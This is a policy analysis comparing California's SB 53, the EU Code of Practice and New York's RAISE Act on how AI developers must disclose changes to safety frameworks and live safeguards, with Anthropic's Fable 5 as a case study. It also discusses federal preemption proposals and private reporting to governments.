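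SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material", so the developer first decides which edits need a justification. The duty covers only the document that serves as the legal framework. If only Anthropic's separate compliance framework counts as that document, SB 53 did not require the company to justify dropping its promise to hold back dangerous models.

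A developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" model must publish a report by the day of release. A system card can serve as this report. The report must state the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. For the models it covers, the act settles much of the 2025 argument over late system cards.

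The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes control.

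Developers may cut material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the public version with the original.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An accusation like the one the Midas Project made over GPT-5.3-Codex brings no fine unless the attorney general pursues it. The act also bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess these risks and report violations. This protection may matter more than the fine, because outsiders rarely learn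 of a violation that doesn't show up in a document.

### The European Union's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Companies sign the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that don't sign must show this another way. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

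The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the rules on revising a framework. Every update must come with a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Companies must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. The Code's examples of such reasons include a safeguard that has become materially less effective. The reassessment must also record any departures from the framework since the previous reassessment, with the reasons for them.

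A company gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to a revised framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, the company also sends the office a Model Report on its risks and safeguards, which it must then keep up to date. The Code calls for companies to publish summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and companies can remove sensitive material from them. A detailed changelog could therefore reach the AI Office without being made public.

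The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with another year's grace for older models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the AI Act, it can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a much more serious threat than California's. But the Commission needs staff to read what it receives, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

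### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), lawmakers agreed to align it with California's act. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

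The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rules as California's law on revised frameworks, release reports, false statements and redactions. It is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A repeated violation can cost $3 million.

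Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it after any material change. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, not changes to safeguards. But the office can make rules that add reporting and publication requirements it thinks would help safety and transparency, so it could probably require better records of those changes without a new law.

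New York is still building the staff to enforce these requirements. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

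| | California's SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revised framework | Public within 30 days, with a justification | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog | Public within 30 days, with a justification |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | To the AI Office before release; public summary where necessary | Public, by release |
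| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Notice to users when a safeguard acts | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Would these rules have covered the change to Fable 5?

In June 2026 Anthropic changed a safeguard on a live product within two days of launching it. This example assumes that Fable 5 was trained with enough computing power to fall under California's act.

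At launch, Anthropic would have had to publish any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. It is arguable whether the hidden limits counted, because they applied to every customer but made answers worse instead of blocking questions. Even if they did, the passage on page 13 of the system card probably satisfied the clause, since the act requires the report as a whole to be conspicuous but has no rule about where in it a restriction should appear. A less candid developer could read the clause narrowly and leave out a hidden limit.

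Anthropic almost certainly had no legal duty to disclose its switch to a visible safeguard. It did not edit its safety framework, which had never called for the limits, so the 30-day rule did not apply. It also did not release a new model. It might have had to publish a new report if it had "substantially modified" Fable 5, but each developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial, and few developers would count a new filter around the same model. Anthropic could probably also have switched from a visible limit to a hidden one without announcing it.

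The ban on false statements might help if a company switched off a biological filter that its system card still described as active. But the ban applies to making a misleading statement, and the act does not expressly require a company to correct a statement that was true when it was made. The ban probably would not cover the limits on AI development, because the act does not list faster AI progress as a catastrophic risk.

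Anthropic's February risk report is a closer match. It left out the contractor platforms where the company's biological classifiers were not running, it appeared after the act took effect, and it concerned a danger on the list. But if nobody responsible for the report knew about the gap, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect the company.

The EU Code comes closer to covering a live safeguard. Its examples of safety measures include filtering requests and training a model to "provide unhelpful responses", and a Model Report must list the topics a model is meant to refuse. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, may have had to update its report when refusals replaced weakened answers, if it treated the limits as a measure against large-scale risk. But that update would have gone to the AI Office, so it would not have helped an engineer decide whether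 to trust an answer.

### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu argues that lawmakers asked for the wrong thing when they required developers to justify changes to their frameworks, because readers also need to know what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the framework's text.

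Microsoft's change to its timetable for discussing improvements shows the difference. The company could justify the change by writing that the new timetable fits better with its other planning. Under Zhu's rule, it would have to write something like "every six months before, at least every twelve now; weaker", which a reader could understand without opening either version of the framework. A company could be just as specific in a changelog under the EU Code, but it could also describe "how" its framework changed in very general terms.

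The existing duties have not obviously helped. Developers failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five revisions after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and it may not apply to every developer in the sample. Zhu points out that an auditor working only from the current framework will accept every unannounced weakening as the normal standard.

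Anthropic promises more than California requires. Its compliance framework commits the company to providing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, but readers still can't compare past entries with the old versions of the text.

Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty "mechanically", but the proposal should require more than a redline if readers need to know whether a change strengthens or weakens a safeguard.

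Cost is a weak objection to listing each change. At half an hour per entry, listing the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would take 43 hours, about a week's work for one person. Legal review would add to the cost, because a company that called a change "stronger" when a regulator thought it weaker might face a claim of misleading the public. The good-faith exception should cover honest disagreements.

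Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California for that reason. A single list could serve every state if the states agreed on what "material" means.

A more realistic danger, as Zhu acknowledges, is that companies will comply in form only. A company could list the loss of an important promise 63rd among 86 changes, or publish a redline that marks every changed comma. A regulator could make this harder by requiring companies to show the old and new wording of each changed commitment, with the weakened ones first.

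The worry that companies will become cautious about promising anything is harder to answer. A company that must publicly list every promise it weakens has a reason to make fewer promises, or to write "may" instead of "will" from the start. SB 53 already creates this incentive by fining companies that break their own frameworks. Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework commits the company to nothing on internal use fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove that the law is the reason. A duty to list changes would probably add only a little to the problem, because the embarrassment of listing a weakened promise deters companies less than a fine for breaking one, which can reach a million dollars. To prevent empty frameworks, lawmakers would have to set a minimum standard for what companies promise, and neither state has done that.

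Zhu's proposal also covers only frameworks, so it would not have applied to Fable 5's limits. A regulator who wanted to cover them would need a separate rule for live safeguards. That rule could require a dated public entry whenever a developer restricts a new subject, changes what happens to flagged requests or stops telling users what happens to them. Developers could still adjust a classifier's sensitivity without disclosing the change.

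### The federal proposals

Congress could override, or "preempt", much of what the states have done. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but in December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

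Several proposals would do this to some degree. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. StateScoop reports that a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to oppose the draft because it would preempt their laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill on Capitol Hill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are the central subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

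The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the harm was on the scale that California's act defines. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

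Critics judged Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and make it much harder for the government to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

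The critics were mainly concerned with stopping dangerous models, but Bullock's prediction also matters for disclosure. If Congress removed the states' publication duties and relied on evaluators of this kind, outsiders would get checks whose quality they can't judge in place of documents they can compare. A national law that kept at least the 30-day rule would be better, since it would give companies one standard and would not depend on which states had acted.

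In November Amodei outlined five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. These go far beyond disclosure, but none of the headings concerns a record of what a developer has changed.

### Telling only the government

The federal government has a private arrangement with developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But after the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result is a licensing system in practice.

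Early private access lets government testers raise a problem before release, when it is easier to fix, but the public can't judge how well the arrangement works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). If officials asked a developer to weaken or strengthen a safeguard, users might notice only that the answers had changed. Forethought's concern about governments pressing companies to alter answers would also be hardest to investigate in this setting.

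California and New York also rely on private disclosure for matters that system cards rarely cover. Large developers must send each state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These could cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the public can't test. Both states exempt these summaries and critical incident reports from public-records requests. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange such reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use.

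Unlike the federal arrangement, the states' private channels follow published rules. Officials must also report to lawmakers each year on the critical incidents they reviewed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The reports will give anonymous totals, so legislators will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies had them or which safeguards failed.
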